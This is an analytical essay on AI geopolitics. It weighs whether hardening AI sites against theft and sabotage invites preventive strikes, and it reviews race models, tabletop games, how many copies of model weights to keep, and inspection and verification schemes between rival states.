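Better protection against theft may give a rival more reason to attack, because a rival that expects to steal a model may worry less about falling behind. Suppose the rival puts its chance of falling behind at 20% when it expects to steal the model, and at 40% when better security protects the weights. If the building is no harder to bomb, the value of an immediate strike rises from −4 to +12.

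Hendrycks and colleagues face a version of this problem in their strategy, because they also want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists. Security that stops criminals but not the most capable states would serve both aims. That compromise becomes harder to maintain as AI gives criminals abilities that only states once had.

To provoke rivals least, governments would start with measures that take months instead of years, such as offline backups and spare electrical transformers. They could then harden sites that run essential services but are too small to support a bid for dominance. They could leave the largest training sites until last, or limit how much they fortify them in exchange for similar limits abroad. A rival would still need a way to tell the two kinds of site apart.

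Evidence about a rival's beliefs would do most to settle the dispute, particularly any sign that the rival prepared for an attack after learning of a hardening program. History is somewhat encouraging. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller describes how the superpowers feared surprise attack in the 1950s but had built much more survivable arsenals by the late 1960s. They did so without a nuclear war, although the Cuban missile crisis fell within that period. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but did not attack.

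### Race models and tabletop games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead examines whether to race at all. In this RAND model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

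The result depends on whether c is smaller or larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected advantage from being the only one to accelerate. If c is smaller, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate even though both would be better off holding back. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and each country will hold back only if it expects the other to. With values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the advantage is 16. The countries would accelerate if c were 10, but could hold back if it were 25.

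Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set their companies' pace and that both countries face the same payoffs and agree about the risks. The model doesn't let either country attack the other or harden anything, so it can't show whether hardening provokes a strike.

It does suggest how protection against theft might affect the race, though Abraham and colleagues don't apply it this way. A country that can steal the winner's model has less to lose by coming second, so B is higher. If c is 10 and B rises from 20 to 60, the advantage of accelerating alone falls from 16 to 8, and restraint becomes stable. Preventing theft would lower B again and restore the prisoner's dilemma. A government could avoid this while still protecting its weights if it credibly promised to share the benefits of AGI.

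*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These results support the fear that vulnerable sites invite attack, but they follow from the payoffs Root assigns to each choice.

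War may be less likely than these incentives imply. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, the country that is behind needs hardened sites at least as much as the leader does, because the leader would make the same calculation about whether to strike.

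RAND designed a tabletop game, Breakwater, to study the choices that Abraham and colleagues leave out. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines the conditions under which competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, and how beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks players will take. It offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which are not enough to decide between the two views of hardening. The game is also built around the possibility of preventive action, so even many plays would be better evidence of how leaders might reason than of how often they would attack.

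Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in another game, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The players knew that no one would die, so they may have been bolder than real governments would be.

CNAS (2026), a US think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development. Organizers could use it to test hardening by running the same scenario with an unprotected site, a partly fortified site and a fully fortified one. If attacks were most common against the partly fortified site, that would support the concern that hardening invites attack before it is finished.

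### Spare copies and the risk of a leak

Hardening against theft favors a few closely watched copies of a model, while resilience favors copies in several places. Suppose each site independently has a 5% chance of leaking the weights over a certain period. With three sites, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. To bring the total back to 5%, the owner would have to cut the risk at each site to about 1.7%.

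Whether another copy is worth that risk depends on how bad an outage would be. Suppose each site also has an independent 10% chance of failing over the same period, and any one site can keep the service running:

| Live copies | Chance of at least one leak | Harm from a total outage, relative to a leak, that justifies the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 9.8% | About half as bad |
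| 3 | 14.3% | 5 times as bad |
| 4 | 18.5% | 48 times as bad |

A second live copy of a model is easy to justify for many services. A third makes sense for a hospital service that runs an older model, because stealing the model would do little harm and an outage could kill patients. Few owners could justify a third copy of a model that could help its user build weapons.

The 14% figure applies only if the sites don't share weaknesses. If they use the same software and administrators, a thief who can enter one can probably enter the others, so each extra copy adds less to the risk of a leak. Using different suppliers reduces the risk of a common outage, but it increases the risk of theft because thieves have several different systems to search for flaws.

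Owners can ease this conflict by keeping most copies encrypted and out of use. Suppose one of the three sites runs the model, the other two hold encrypted backups, and a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining the separately stored key. The total chance of a leak is then about 5.5%. The owner could divide the key among five people and require any three of them to unlock a backup, so that one recruited employee could not unlock it alone and one absent employee would not prevent the others from doing so.

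Encrypted backups take longer to start, and an attacker might disable the main site to make the owner unlock a backup site. The backup site therefore needs its full protection in place before anyone releases the key. Encryption also doesn't help much when a training run is spread over several sites, because every site has to use the weights unencrypted.

Security tests could show how many copies of a system are safe to keep. After breaking into one site, testers could try the same method on the others to see how far the risks overlap. Owners could also time the recovery from an encrypted backup. Few services would need a second live copy if recovery took an hour, but many would if it took three days.

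### Openness and the weaknesses it reveals

Rival governments are more likely to believe promises they can check. Inspections, audits and incident reports make checking possible, but they also produce information an attacker would want. An inspector who comes to count chips may also see which pumps cool them and where the guards stand.

Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions toward Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own AI infrastructure, and these aims conflict. A government can publish its policy and keep the locations of its infrastructure secret, but a rival that suspects secret training sites will have trouble believing the policy. Hidden sites would also undermine the inspections that MAIM's supporters want.

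As a rough test, inspections make a site safer only if they reduce the rival's fear by a larger factor than they increase its chance of a successful strike. In the strike example, with a loss of 100 and a cost of 20, an immediate strike is worthwhile only if the rival's fear multiplied by its chance of success exceeds 20%. At the hardened site, the product is 12% (40% times 30%). If inspections halved the rival's fear to 20% but revealed information that doubled its chance of success to 60%, the product would still be 12% and the site would be no safer.

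RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* analyzes verification with a two-stage model. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it complies with an agreement, races openly or cheats in secret. The main result is that restraint between rivals depends on oversight at home, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that they are complying. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to get AGI first will stop only if it expects to be caught.

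Detection also deters cheating less as AGI gets closer, because less time remains for punishment. Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating, and its rival can punish it by withdrawing cooperation worth 20 a year. With five years left, the cheater would lose 100, so a 30% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. With two years left, the chance must be 75%. With one year left, even certain detection is not enough. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result when the countries in their model choose repeatedly, since restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

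Governments therefore have to build verification well before they think they need it. RAND also recommends agreements that link a state's position after AGI to its behavior beforehand. For example, a country might promise access to AGI's benefits only to rivals that had kept their commitments.

Restraint also depends on whichever country finds transparency more burdensome. RAND suggests that a state consider helping its rival build oversight through technical assistance or shared monitoring systems. This may conflict with CNAS's recommendation that US resources and technology not aid China's AI development. A tool that only records how chips are used would be easier to share than one that also improves the rival's security or computing.

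Hendrycks and colleagues propose using an AI verifier to reveal less during an inspection. The verifier would read a project's code and commands on site, then report only whether the project complied with an agreement. The report could be a few bytes long, so even a site with strict limits on outgoing data could send it. The host could erase the verifier afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember what the site looked like. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

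Both governments would have to trust the verifier. The host might suspect that the machine had a hidden spying function, and the inspecting state might suspect that the host had tampered with it. Confidential computing, which RAND recommends for this purpose, could show both sides which software was running, but it offers little protection against a host that keeps the machine in its own building. The two governments might need to examine the hardware together and keep it under joint seals.

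Audits and incident reports are easier to arrange because they don't require a rival's inspectors. A domestic regulator could read the full record at the company, give other companies the details they need to repair the flaw, and publish a summary after they have repaired it. Keeping the record at the company avoids creating a central archive of every developer's weaknesses. It would be a mistake to rely on companies' own summaries if companies behave as they did in the game Axios covered, where technology firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally.

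Governments could test these arrangements before relying on them. In a trial facility, one team could hide forbidden training runs among permitted ones while inspectors tried to find them. A second team would receive everything the inspectors had learned and try to disable the site. The results would show how much cheating each kind of inspection catches and how much its findings would help an attacker. For incident reports, governments could measure how many companies repair a disclosed flaw before attackers use it.
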